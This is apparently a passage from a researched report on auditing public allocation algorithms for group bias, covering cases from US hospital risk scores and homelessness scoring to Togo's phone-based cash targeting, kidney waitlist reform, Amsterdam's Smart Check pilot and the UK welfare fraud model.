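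The 46.5% comes from a simulation. The team swapped a white patient above the cutoff for a Black patient below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The procedure only replaces white patients with Black ones, so it never brings in a sicker white patient from below the cutoff. It also uses illnesses recorded in the year the algorithm was predicting, which no model could know in advance. The 46.5% measures how large the disparity was, and a hospital should not expect a better model to produce that figure.

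The team tested the effect of changing the target separately. They trained three new models on two-thirds of the data and applied them to the remaining third:

| Method of selection | Black share of those selected |
|---|---|
| Original algorithm, above the 97th percentile | 17.7% |
| Original algorithm after the simulated swaps | 46.5% |
| New model predicting total cost, top 3% | 14.1% |
| New model predicting avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), top 3% | 21.0% |
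| New model predicting active chronic conditions, top 3% | 26.7% |
| Patients who actually enrolled | 19.2% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of selected patients, from 14.1% to 26.7%. The patients selected by the chronic-conditions model accounted for 14.8% of all active chronic conditions, compared with 10.5% under the cost model. They accounted for a smaller share of costs, 12.1% instead of 16.5%, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme to save money.

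Doctors made little difference to the share of enrolled patients who were Black. The actual share was 19.2%, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, and the difference was not statistically significant in the paper's test. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

### What has happened since

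Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their study. The company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The researchers and the company then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

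On the day the paper came out, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, telling it to show that its Impact Pro algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* reports that in 2020 Congress asked a federal health agency to review algorithms that use race or ethnicity. That request covered a somewhat different problem, since the cost algorithm did not use race.

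A later paper, *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024), shows that when only a poor target is available, giving a model as much data as possible, as developers usually do, can make it worse at predicting the outcome that matters. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a more heavily policed area, that person is more likely to be arrested again, so a model trained on arrests will give them a higher score if it has their address. But they have probably committed fewer offences, because a larger share of offences leads to arrest where policing is heavy. If the area itself has little effect on behaviour, the model will predict offending better without data on where people live.

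More generally, let *Y* be the true outcome, *Y′* the recorded target, *Z* the input in question and *X* the other inputs. Leaving out *Z* improves predictions of *Y* if, on average,

Cov(*Y*, *Z* | *X*) and Cov(*Y′*, *Z* | *X*) have opposite signs.

The condition means that, among people who are alike on the other inputs, *Z* rises with the recorded target but falls with the true outcome *Y*, or the reverse. The proof assumes that the model's prediction is linear in *Z*. The condition is hard to check, because an agency that knew *Y* could usually train the model on it directly.

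Zanger-Tishler and colleagues applied the idea to a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer's team had released. They trained two models to predict cost, one on 150 inputs, including past costs and demographics, and the other on only the 128 that described current health. However many places the programme had, the smaller model found more of the patients who had at least three chronic illnesses the following year. It also enrolled more Black patients. An agency that can't change what its model predicts may still be able to reduce the harm by dropping inputs, though this result needs repeating on real records.

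### Hospital readmission models

Since 2012 the US government has fined hospitals with too many readmissions. Many hospitals use models to predict which patients will return within 30 days, so they can give those patients extra support. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (Wang, Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tested three models on 10.6 million discharges in Maryland and Florida between 2016 and 2019. Two of them, LACE and HOSPITAL, are simple points scores. The third came from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs public health insurance, and the team tested it both as published and after retraining on local data.

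Every model missed a larger share of white patients' readmissions and wrongly flagged a larger share of the Black patients who did not return. The figures for Florida were:

| Model | Readmissions missed, white | Readmissions missed, Black | False positive rate, white | False positive rate, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LACE | 71% | 60% | 12% | 18% |
| HOSPITAL, without two blood tests missing from the data | 71% | 59% | 12% | 14% |
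| CMS, as published | 47% | 28% | 34% | 47% |
| CMS, retrained | 41% | 28% | 30% | 38% |

Low-income patients differed from other patients in the same direction, by smaller amounts.

Wang and colleagues warn against concluding from these figures that white patients miss out on support while hospitals waste it on Black patients. Black patients had more additional illnesses and longer stays, so some who did not return may have needed to. They may have put off care, or gone to a hospital in another state, which the data would not show. White patients may be more willing to return when their risk is low. The study did not test these explanations directly, though they fit earlier research on who uses hospitals.

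The published figures for Florida imply that LACE's precision was higher for Black patients than for white patients. There, 17.1% of Black patients and 13.9% of white patients were readmitted, while LACE flagged 21.3% and 14.8%. Combined with the shares of readmitted patients that LACE missed, these rates imply that about 32% of the Black patients it flagged were readmitted, compared with 27% of the white patients. If a hospital cut support for Black patients because of their higher false positive rate, it would be taking help from the group whose flags were more often correct.

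A hospital choosing a model may not have records to test it on. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) presents a checklist for this situation. The user defines what the model predicts and how the hospital will use it, then answers 11 questions using published evidence. The questions cover six possible sources of bias: the target, the model's design, unrepresentative training data, uneven measurement, a lack of testing by group, and the way people use the output.

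The team applied the checklist to LACE, HOSPITAL and two other common models, HATRIX and Johns Hopkins ACG. No published study had compared any of the four models' performance between racial or income groups. All four predict hospital use instead of need, a weakness they share with models that predict cost. LACE and HOSPITAL raised the most concerns and HATRIX the fewest.

Yet when Wang and Weiner's team later tested HOSPITAL on real discharges, it had some of the smallest racial gaps of the models they compared. The checklist helps in deciding what to test, but its ratings don't predict the results. The ratings also depend on how much the developers chose to publish.

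### Homelessness scores

Several audits have examined the VI-SPDAT, the questionnaire that many US agencies have used to rank homeless people for housing. C4 Innovations' *CES Racial Equity Analysis 2019* (2019), a study with four local homelessness systems, found that people of colour scored lower on average than white people, and a lower score means lower priority.

Journalists carried out the largest of these audits. The Markup's *How We Investigated L.A.'s Homelessness Scoring System* (2023) analysed 139,931 assessments from 2016 to 2022, which reporters obtained from the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority through a public records request. Among adults, 32% of white people scored in the top band, compared with 28% of Latino people and 26% of Black people. The gaps shrank slightly but remained after the reporters adjusted for age, sex, veteran status, area and year. Black adults scored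 lower on every component of the questionnaire. The widest gap was on substance use, where 24% of Black adults and 35% of white adults received a point.

These figures alone can't show that the questionnaire understated Black people's need. Black adults might have used drugs less, or they might have been less willing to tell an interviewer about their drug use. To separate these explanations, an auditor needs a measure of need that doesn't come from the interview.

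Researchers at two Los Angeles universities had such a measure. USC Today's *Report combines social work, AI to address racial bias in housing* describes their three-year project with the homelessness agency, in which they compared scores with later harms such as jail or death. The Markup's *L.A. Is Changing How It Scores Vulnerability of Unhoused People* (2024) reports that they concluded the questionnaire favoured white people and was "not much more accurate than a random guess at predicting vulnerability".

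The agency told The Markup that it knew of "troubling racial disparities" in the scores, but that the researchers had not found them reflected in housing placements. A 2018 agency report gives this some support. Black people were slightly over-represented in its permanent housing programmes relative to their share of the homeless population, and Latino people slightly under-represented, according to Route Fifty's *L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing Gives Unhoused Black and Latino People Lower Priority Scores* (2023). But people can also find housing outside the matching system, and a group with greater need should have a larger share of places. The Markup could not test the agency's claim because its data showed only each person's latest status.

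By February 2024 the agency had reduced the score's influence. Anyone who scored at least eight out of 17 could receive priority, whereas previously the highest scorers came first. The agency was still using the old questionnaire for permanent housing while it planned a revised one.

Allegheny County replaced the questionnaire with its predictive model in 2020. Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, studied 6,542 assessments of single adults from January 2018 to March 2022. They ran the new model on the records of people assessed before the change to compare both scores for the same people. The questionnaire had given white clients an average of 8.4 out of 16 and Black clients 7.5. The new model gave the two groups similar averages, 6.3 and 6.5 out of 10.

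More equal scores did not close the gap in services. Before the change, housing providers enrolled 17.6% of white clients and 14.5% of Black clients. Afterwards they enrolled 23.3% and 19.5%. A Black client's relative likelihood of enrolment went from 0.82 to 0.84, which is practically no change. (Enrolment also doesn't guarantee a home.)

Much of the remaining gap came from a backup procedure. When the county has too little data on someone, staff ask a shorter set of questions, and the higher of the two scores determines that person's priority. White clients were more likely to have too little data, so the backup score determined priority for 20.7% of them and only 8.0% of Black clients. Among everyone who took the backup assessment, providers enrolled 30.0% of white clients and 15.4% of Black clients. When the model's score determined priority, enrolment rates were similar for white and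 Black clients.

Only 399 assessments used the backup, and some of the difference may reflect eligibility rules that favour people with long spells of homelessness. After Cheng and colleagues adjusted for such factors, the estimated gap was about as large but no longer statistically significant. Even so, the study shows why an audit should cover the whole procedure. Eticas, the county's outside auditor, reviewed the model before launch, so it could not have found a disparity caused by the backup.

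The study has other weaknesses. The change of tools coincided with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the county also changed its housing practices. Cheng and colleagues used the model's score as their measure of risk and did not check what later happened to clients, so any flaw in the model's target variables would carry over into their results. One of the researchers had led the model's development. The county reviewed a draft but had no power to block publication, and its comments led to additional checks.

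### Child-welfare screening scores

Allegheny County also scores reports of possible child abuse or neglect. Staff who take the calls see the score and decide whether to investigate. An audit therefore has to separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the people using it.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined how call screeners responded to the tool, including when the score was wrong. It compared investigation rates for Black and white children before and after the tool's introduction, and checked whether staff overrode the tool's recommendations more often for one group. It did not find that differences in how staff followed the tool added to existing racial disparities.

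A later study concluded that staff reduced the racial disparities in the tool's recommendations. In April 2022 county employees told the researchers that the county's own analysis used a different dataset and prepared the data differently. They also said that the variable the researchers had used to identify children contained errors. The researchers agreed on new steps with a county analyst and reran the analysis, as they explain in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022). They did not have the corrected identifier when they wrote the original paper. Outside auditors can easily make this kind of mistake, so it helps if the agency checks their data before they publish.

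*Better Together?* (2025), a more recent field experiment in child protection, compared decisions made with and without access to a risk score. Among children whose scores were below the median, giving staff the score reduced racial disparities in investigations. The paper suggests that staff may have assumed a higher risk for Black children until they saw the score, so the tool seems to have corrected errors by staff. This differs from Allegheny, where staff seem to have corrected the tool's errors. The result depends on the errors that staff and the tool would each make alone. The paper calls for tests in places with different families and staff training.

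### What the records leave out

Agencies learn little about people they don't select. If nobody investigates a report of child abuse, the agency may never find out whether it was true. Suppose an agency investigates 20% of the reports about one group and confirms half of those. The share of all reports that were true could be anywhere from 10%, if none of the uninvestigated reports were true, to 90%, if all of them were. An auditor can narrow this range only by making assumptions about the uninvestigated reports or by finding other evidence.

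The best evidence comes from selecting some people at random. DWP does this for the control group in its fraud checks, and a study of US tax audits used returns the tax authority had chosen at random. Random selection is harder to justify when an investigation is as intrusive as a child-welfare inquiry.

Selection can also change the outcome that an auditor wants to measure. Suppose two groups each have 100 people, all with the same score and a 50% chance of a crisis if they stay homeless. A home halves that chance. If the agency houses 40 people from group A and 20 from group B, the records will show about 40 crises in A and 45 in B. An auditor might conclude that the score understates need in B, although need was equal and B got fewer homes. This was less of a problem for Obermeyer and colleagues, because only 1.3% of their observations were of patients in the programme, and they ran checks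 to rule out a large effect on health.

Some need never enters the records. The count of chronic conditions, for example, includes only those a doctor has diagnosed. Black patients in the hospital data had fewer outpatient visits than white patients, 4.3 a year compared with 4.9, so they may have had more undiagnosed illness. If so, the true gap in health was larger than the audit found. People who never apply for housing or see a doctor don't appear in the data, so an audit that compares scores can't include them.

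Records are also a poor guide to whether staff followed a score. In one hospital readmission programme, enrolment matched the score for only 65% of patients, according to the 2022 checklist paper. Cheng and colleagues found that before Allegheny County introduced its model, the model's score had no clear link to who got housing services. Afterwards, each additional point raised the odds of enrolment by about 35%. That is good evidence that the score influenced decisions overall, but it can't show why a particular person got a place. A caseworker who agrees with the score may have followed it or reached the same view independently. To tell which, an agency would have to record the caseworker's judgement before showing them the score.

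## Simulations and controlled tests of allocation rules

A new allocation rule has no past decisions to audit, but the team proposing it can apply it to past applicants and compare the results across groups before anyone's help depends on it.

### Replaying past applicants under a new rule

A simulation of this kind has four steps:

1. Take a set of past applicants or survey respondents, with group data and some measure of need or outcome.
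2. Fix the capacity, such as the number of payments or homes.
3. Apply the current rule to these people, then the new one, and record whom each would select.
4. Compare the groups' selection rates, coverage or expected outcomes under both rules.

A simulation can apply two allocation rules to the same people, so a difference in results can't come from a change in who applied. The difficulty is measuring success. If a rule is meant to reach the poorest, researchers can use a survey to identify who is poor, whether or not they got help. But when the aim is to produce the best outcomes, researchers have to estimate how people would have done with help they never received.

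Two papers from 2022 illustrate these two cases. Both are in the sample of Esnaashari and colleagues, who don't say whether either is among the three papers they counted as checking for bias.

### Cash transfers in Togo

In April 2020 Togo's government launched Novissi, an emergency cash programme for people who lost work in the Covid-19 lockdown. When it extended the programme to the country's 100 poorest cantons (small districts), it had no register of household incomes and only enough money for 29% of those who registered. To choose recipients, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues built a model that uses records of calls, texts and mobile payments to estimate how poor each phone subscriber is (*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, 2022).

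The team compared the model with other rules in two simulations. One used a 2020 phone survey of 8,915 people, mostly in the 100 cantons. The other imagined a national programme, using 4,171 households from a 2018–19 survey. Each rule selected 29% of people, and the team counted how many of the poorest 29% it reached:

| Rule | Coverage, rural programme | Coverage, national programme |
|---|---|---|
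| Phone-based model | 47% | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures (large districts) first | 39% | 45% |
| Poorest cantons first | 33% | 48% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts first | 32% | 40% |
| Farm workers first | 41% | 52% |
| Informal workers first, as in Novissi's first phase | 22% | 24% |
| Random selection | 30% | 29% |

The phone model did best in the rural programme, but it missed more than half of the poorest people. Novissi's original rule would have done worse than a lottery, because informal workers were not the poorest group.

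Aiken and colleagues then checked for bias by sex, ethnicity, religion, age, disability, number of children and marital status. They used two measures. One is the share of a group that a rule selects minus the share that is truly among the poorest 29%, which works out as

gap = (people wrongly included − people wrongly excluded) ÷ group size.

The two kinds of error can cancel out. If a group of 100 has 29 poor members and the rule selects 29 people, the gap is zero even if only 15 of those selected are poor. The second measure helps by comparing each person's predicted poverty rank with their true rank. An auditor can then see whether a rule consistently ranks one group as richer than it is.

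The phone model was not systematically more likely to mistakenly exclude poor women than poor men. Aiken and colleagues also found no significant exclusion errors for particular ethnic groups, religions, age groups or household types, though accuracy differed slightly between groups. No rule selected every group in proportion to its poverty, and the geographic rules produced the largest gaps. Choosing whole districts can therefore treat ethnic groups less evenly than a complex model does, even though choosing by district looks more neutral.

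This check is more thorough than those in most allocation papers, but it covers the hypothetical national programme, not the rural one that paid people. The phone survey had not recorded all the characteristics, so the team used the older survey. That survey described heads of household, and women who head households may differ from other women. In the phone survey, the share of women changed little during registration but did change at the model's selection step. This change could reflect a real difference in poverty or a model error.

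The simulation also left out people without phones, who could not receive the money under any of the rules. In rural Togo, 33% of women and 71% of men owned a phone in 2018–19. If the model reached 47% of poor phone owners of each sex, it would reach about 16% of all poor rural women and 33% of all poor rural men. The true gap was probably smaller, since phone ownership was rising and people could share a handset and register with their own SIM cards. Even so, the phone requirement may have disadvantaged women far more than the model did.

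Finally, the team used the same measure of poverty to train the model and to judge its results, so the check could not detect the kind of label bias found in the hospital cost algorithm.

### Housing for homeless young people

In *Learning Resource Allocation Policies from Observational Data*, Rahmattalabi, Vayanos and colleagues (2022) studied a rule meant to produce the best results, using records on 10,922 homeless young people in 16 US communities from 2015 to 2017. Many communities scored young people from 0 to 17 with a youth version of the VI-SPDAT questionnaire. Its guidance recommended long-term supportive housing for scores of 8 or more, a short-term rent subsidy for scores of 4 to 7, and basic services for everyone else.

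These cutoffs were not based on evidence about who benefits from which service. Rahmattalabi and colleagues grouped young people by how much each kind of housing seemed to help them, then used an optimiser to decide which groups should be eligible for each kind. Among those eligible, housing goes to whoever has waited longest. The optimiser maximises the share of people who leave homelessness and stay housed. In the fair version, it must also keep that share above a minimum in every racial or age group.

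A randomised trial would show what each service achieves, but such trials may be unethical or impractical in social services, as *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023), a similar study in Los Angeles, points out. Rahmattalabi and colleagues instead estimated the outcome of each service for each person as

predicted outcome + (actual outcome − predicted outcome) ÷ probability of receiving that service.

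The second part is zero for people who did not receive the service. For those who did, it corrects the predictions using their real outcomes, with more weight on people who were unlikely to receive that service. The average is right if either the outcome predictions or the probabilities of receiving the service are right, so the method has some protection against a bad model.

| Rule | Stable exits, everyone | Stable exits, worst-off racial group | Average wait |
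|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended cutoffs | 63% | 61% | 182 days |
| What communities actually did | 73% | 69% | 157 days |
| New rule, fair by race | 76% | 76% | 143 days |

The new rule beats the recommended cutoffs by 13 percentage points but actual practice by only 3, because staff did not follow the cutoffs exactly. Its advantage over actual practice is larger for the worst-off racial group, at 7 points.

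The team also simulated a single queue in which everyone had the same chance of each kind of housing. Black young people appeared to do worst under that rule. Equal selection rates did not produce equal results, because people differed in how much each service helped them.

The new rule uses race directly to reach 76% for the worst-off group. Black young people with middling scores qualify for supportive housing, while others with the same scores do not. The project's advisory board, which included housing providers and people who had been homeless, had asked for special provision for historically disadvantaged groups. When the team required the same eligibility for everyone with a given score, the worst-off group's rate fell to 73%, still above actual practice. For age groups, the same requirement lowered the worst-off group's rate from 74% to 69%, compared with 64% in actual practice.

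These figures are much less certain than those from Togo. The team had to drop 4,713 young people, 43% of the total, because their outcomes were pending or unknown. If caseworkers gave supportive housing to people who seemed more motivated, and the records don't show motivation, the estimates will overstate the housing's effect. The optimiser also pooled housing from all 16 communities, although a flat in one can't go to someone in another. The bias check used only three racial groups, because Hispanic, Asian, Native American and Pacific Islander young people were too few to analyse separately and were combined as "Other". A rule could serve one of these groups badly without lowering the result for "Other" by much.

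### Simulations of health algorithms

*Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health* (Tipton, Leas and Flores, 2023), a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, shows that simulations can find very different kinds of gaps. It covers research from 2011 to early 2023 and includes 17 studies that measured an algorithm's effect on racial disparities in care or health. Eleven simulated the effect with real patients' data, one simulated it with synthetic data, and five examined algorithms in use.

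Five of the 17 studies linked algorithms to narrower gaps, 11 found that algorithms preserved or widened them, and one found no effect. These counts don't show what share of health algorithms are harmful, because researchers tend to study algorithms they already suspect, and the review's category of 11 combines algorithms that widened a gap with those that left it in place. Tipton and colleagues rated the risk of unreliable results as moderate in 12 studies and high in five.

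Three simulations examined scores that hospitals might use to ration intensive care in a crisis, when priority goes to patients with a better chance of survival. None of the scores used race, but Black patients were less likely to die than white patients with the same score. Ranking patients by these scores would therefore have given Black patients too low a priority.

A before-and-after study examined the lung transplant allocation score that the US introduced in 2005. Before the change, 44% of Black patients and 31% of white patients died or became too ill for surgery within three years of joining the waiting list. Afterwards, the figures were 14% and 13%. Other changes in care over the decade may have contributed to the improvement. Simulations avoid this problem by applying both rules to the same patients.

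Simulations of the same policy can produce different results. Two studies compared official US criteria for lung cancer screening with a model that predicts each person's risk. Among 883 people in a lung cancer cohort, the 2013 criteria would have excluded 48% of Black patients and 35% of white patients. Adding everyone the model rated high-risk reduced both figures to 26%. But in a survey of 41,544 current and former smokers, a version of the model made 31% of Black people and 36% of white people eligible. The first study comes close to measuring coverage, while the second measures selection rates, so the model could close the gap in coverage without closing the gap in selection rates.

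### Kidney waiting lists after a change of formula

Predictions about US kidney allocation can be compared with what happened. Doctors estimate kidney function from a blood test, and patients can start building up waiting time once the estimate falls to 20 or below. From 1999 a common formula raised the estimate for Black patients, by about 16–18% according to ConsultantLive. A Black patient whose estimate would have been between about 17 and 20 without the increase therefore appeared too healthy to qualify.

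The national transplant network banned race-adjusted formulas in July 2022. From January 2023, it also told hospitals to backdate the waiting time of Black patients whom the old formula had delayed (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024, *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*). To backdate a patient's waiting time, a hospital needs an old test result that was above 20 with the race adjustment and would have been 20 or below without it.

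Elaine Ku and colleagues simulated how different formulas for estimating kidney function would affect waiting time, according to UCSF's *For Black patients, nixing 'race adjustment' may improve kidney transplant odds* (2022). They compared how long Black and white patients had between qualifying for the transplant list and reaching kidney failure. A new formula based on the same blood test as the old one gave the two groups more similar times than a formula based on a different blood marker. Ku described these as preliminary data on how the formulas "would theoretically affect" waiting time, Medical Xpress reported in *How might eliminating race-based adjustments in estimates of kidney function affect kidney transplant waitlisting?* (2022).

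The best evidence on what happened next comes from Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, whose study of 181,314 transplant candidates appeared in March 2026. They compared the level and trend of transplant rates before and after the credits began. HealthDay (2026) gives the main results:

| | Black candidates | All other candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate change, transplants per 1,000 listings | +5.3 | +0.6 (not significant) |
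| Later change per month | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Rates later fell at the same pace for both groups, so Black candidates seem to have kept their relative gain. By June 2025, 21,119 people had received credits, with a median of 1.7 years. White patients still had the highest transplant rate, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). Lyden and colleagues had found a similar rise for Black candidates in earlier data, and no apparent difference between Black and other candidates in waiting-list deaths after the policy began.

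A simulation that gave the credit to everyone the old formula had delayed would have overstated the effect. Fewer than one in three Black candidates received the credit. It depends on old records, so it helps patients who had little contact with doctors the least. Some candidates had reached kidney failure before any doctor diagnosed them, and Khazanchi suggested that some hospitals had fewer resources to search for old records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found that 109 of 274 eligible Black patients at one transplant centre received credit, while 104 lacked the necessary laboratory results.

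Simulations also usually assume that people behave as they did before, which can be wrong. In a study that Tipton and colleagues reviewed, Black patients with new kidney failure joined the waiting list at a rate 19% below that of white patients before an earlier reform of kidney allocation, in 2014, and 12% below afterwards. Doctors who knew about the new rules may have changed whom they put forward. Replaying the old waiting list under the new rules would have missed the change in who joined, because it keeps the list fixed.

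Applicants can also change their behavior in response to an allocation rule. Aiken and colleagues warn that if Togo repeatedly gave money to those who spent least on their phones, people might cut their phone spending to qualify. Their model was 10–14% less precise when it used data about 18 months old, possibly in part because phone habits and incomes had changed. A pilot with real applicants can detect some of these responses, but a short one may end before people adapt.

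### Changing only the group marker

An auditor can run a paired-input test without data on past outcomes. The auditor makes two copies of a record, changes only the group marker in one, and compares the algorithm's results for both. Since everything else is identical, a consistent difference must come from the marker.

This test would have revealed the race adjustment in the old kidney formula with a single pair, because a fixed formula always produces the same result from the same inputs.

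Language models are harder to test because their answers can vary between runs. Suppose a council uses one to summarise social care notes. An auditor could turn a man's notes into a woman's by changing names, titles and pronouns, then check whether both summaries mention the same needs and describe them as equally serious. Some details, such as a history of prostate cancer, can't apply to both sexes, so the auditor has to remove them from both copies or leave out that record. Summarising each copy several times shows how much the summaries differ by chance. Even a consistent difference in wording would not prove that anyone gets less care, because a social worker still reads the summary and makes a decision.

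The same method works for a model that ranks people for housing. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 pairs, and the model ranks both versions equally in 900. It ranks the man higher in 60 of the remaining pairs and the woman higher in 40. The test for bias uses only those 100 pairs, and an unbiased model would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. The auditor should also vary the order in which people appear in the list, in case the model favours whoever comes first.

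Paired tests can't detect disparities that arise through traits other than the one being changed. Of the 18 health algorithms in the federal review, 14 did not use race or ethnicity, so changing a patient's race would not change these algorithms' results. Yet the 14 include at least nine of the 13 algorithms that preserved or widened racial gaps. One of the 14 is the hospital cost algorithm that Obermeyer's team audited. Likewise, a paired test of Togo's phone model would not reveal that fewer women than men own phones.

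A rule that passes a paired test can also produce worse results than one that fails. In the homelessness study, the recommended cutoffs would pass because two people with the same score qualify for the same housing whatever their race. The new rule with race-specific eligibility would fail, but in the simulation it did far better for the worst-off racial group. The version of the new rule with equal eligibility at each score would pass too, so an agency could obtain most of the estimated gain without using race.

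## Tests on live welfare systems in Amsterdam and the UK

A live test runs a model on new applications while staff are still deciding them. Simulations rerun old cases, so they can't show how a model will treat future applicants. Amsterdam and the UK have both run live tests of models used to choose which benefit applications get extra scrutiny. Amsterdam dropped its model after the test, while the UK kept using its model despite large disparities.

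### What Amsterdam wanted from Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators. The investigators may request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, an algorithm meant to eventually replace the caseworker at the first step. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more errors, and projected that this would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

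The fullest account of the Amsterdam test is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The city gave the reporters several versions of its welfare model and data on how it had scored real applicants, so they could repeat some of the city's tests.

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that essentially adds up a separate effect for each input, so staff can see what raised a person's score. It had 15 inputs, including earlier benefit applications, total assets and the number of addresses on file. An older Amsterdam system, the Fraud Scorecard, had used gender, parenthood, education and neighbourhood. The city left gender, nationality and age out of Smart Check and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes.

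The training data were 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab, whose university lab the city consulted, warned that a model trained on such data could repeat caseworkers' past mistakes about an ethnic group. Another weakness was that caseworkers had picked people to investigate because something looked wrong, but the model would have to score every applicant.

Officials decided that a fair model would spread wrongful investigations evenly across groups. This is close to requiring equal false positive rates.

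The city also consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. The council persuaded officials to use fewer variables and leave out age. It still opposed the project, and in March 2022 it argued that the algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It asked the city to stop, but the city continued.

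### The first bias test and the correction

In May 2022 Amsterdam's analysts tested the initial model and found that it wrongly flagged migrants and men more often than other applicants. They also examined which people caseworkers had wrongly flagged, a comparison that agencies rarely make before they introduce a model, and found that caseworkers had wrongly flagged migrants and men less often than other applicants.

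| Who or what did the flagging | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Initial model, May 2022 | Non-Dutch applicants; people with a non-Western nationality, nearly twice as often as people with a Western one; men, by 14% |
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals; women |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | No difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants |
| Corrected model, live pilot | Dutch nationals; women; applicants with children |

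To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Applicants with a non-Western nationality who had made significant errors received less weight, and those with a Western nationality received more. If the first group had more often lived at several addresses, for example, the initial model might have learned to treat several addresses as a warning sign, and the new weights would weaken that link. The team needed nationality data to set the weights, even though the model never used nationality as an input.

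Lighthouse confirmed that, on the old data, the reweighted model was equally likely to wrongly flag Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry for Smart Check in the national algorithm register, the Municipality of Amsterdam reported that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

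Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that reweighting by nationality could leave other biases in place. For example, the model might treat migrants fairly on average but still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain areas. Such biases are harder to detect in smaller groups.

### The live pilot

The pilot ran from April to July 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model scored each one, and a member of staff also reviewed it.

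Smart Check flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigation. It was now more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the reverse of the first test. Lighthouse also found that it wrongly flagged applicants with children more often. The city told the reporters that it had not checked for this in its own bias analysis.

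It is unclear why the bias reversed. The new weights may have overcorrected, or new applicants may have differed from the people caseworkers used to send for investigation. Chance could also have contributed, because 1,600 applications is a small sample for measuring bias. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women with nothing wrong in their applications, and the model flagged about 5% of them. The city would have had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about three percentage points, such as 3.5% against 6.5%. To have the same chance of detecting a relative difference of 14%, like the one between men and women in the first test, it would have needed about 16,000 people of each sex.

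A pilot of this size can therefore expose a large bias but can't rule out a moderate one. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. The team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project. He later said a biased algorithm would have been very hard to justify. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

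Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own test had found their decisions biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that this choice also had biased results. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why AI should be held to a higher standard than people. The pilot results weaken their point, because the model was no more accurate, flagged more people than planned, and was biased against the same two groups as the caseworkers. The city therefore had little reason to switch, but it still needed to correct the bias in its existing process. According to the Pulitzer Center article, it promised a report on human bias in welfare decisions but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

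### The UK model before 2025

DWP, the UK welfare department, once required people to attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance on their first Universal Credit payment. In 2021 it began using a machine-learning model, alongside other fraud controls, to flag risky requests.

The public learned little about the model at first. In May 2023 a member of parliament asked whether DWP had assessed its effect on equality. The minister, Tom Pursglove, replied that DWP had done an equalities assessment of the trials but had no plans to publish the trial results, because fraudsters could exploit them. Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2023) reproduces the answer. Secrecy is easier to defend for the model's inputs than for its results by group, because someone who knows the inputs can adjust a false claim to avoid detection. A table of referral rates by age is less useful to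 a fraudster, and DWP published one two years later.

The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises government spending, put pressure on DWP by concluding that it had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning. According to the Public Law Project, the legal charity whose evidence the committee used, DWP admitted that its pilot "did not work very well at first". The department promised to try new models on a small group before using them widely, and to publish its fairness analyses. The charity was still concerned that DWP would not explain how it would decide that a system was non-discriminatory.

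An internal analysis from February 2024, which the charity obtained under freedom of information law, found statistically significant differences in both referrals and outcomes for every characteristic it tested (age, disability, marital status and nationality). It did not test race, sex, religion or sexual orientation. The analysts had expected differences by age and disability because older and disabled claimants tend to receive larger payments. They reported no immediate concerns about discrimination, since staff make the final decision in every case.

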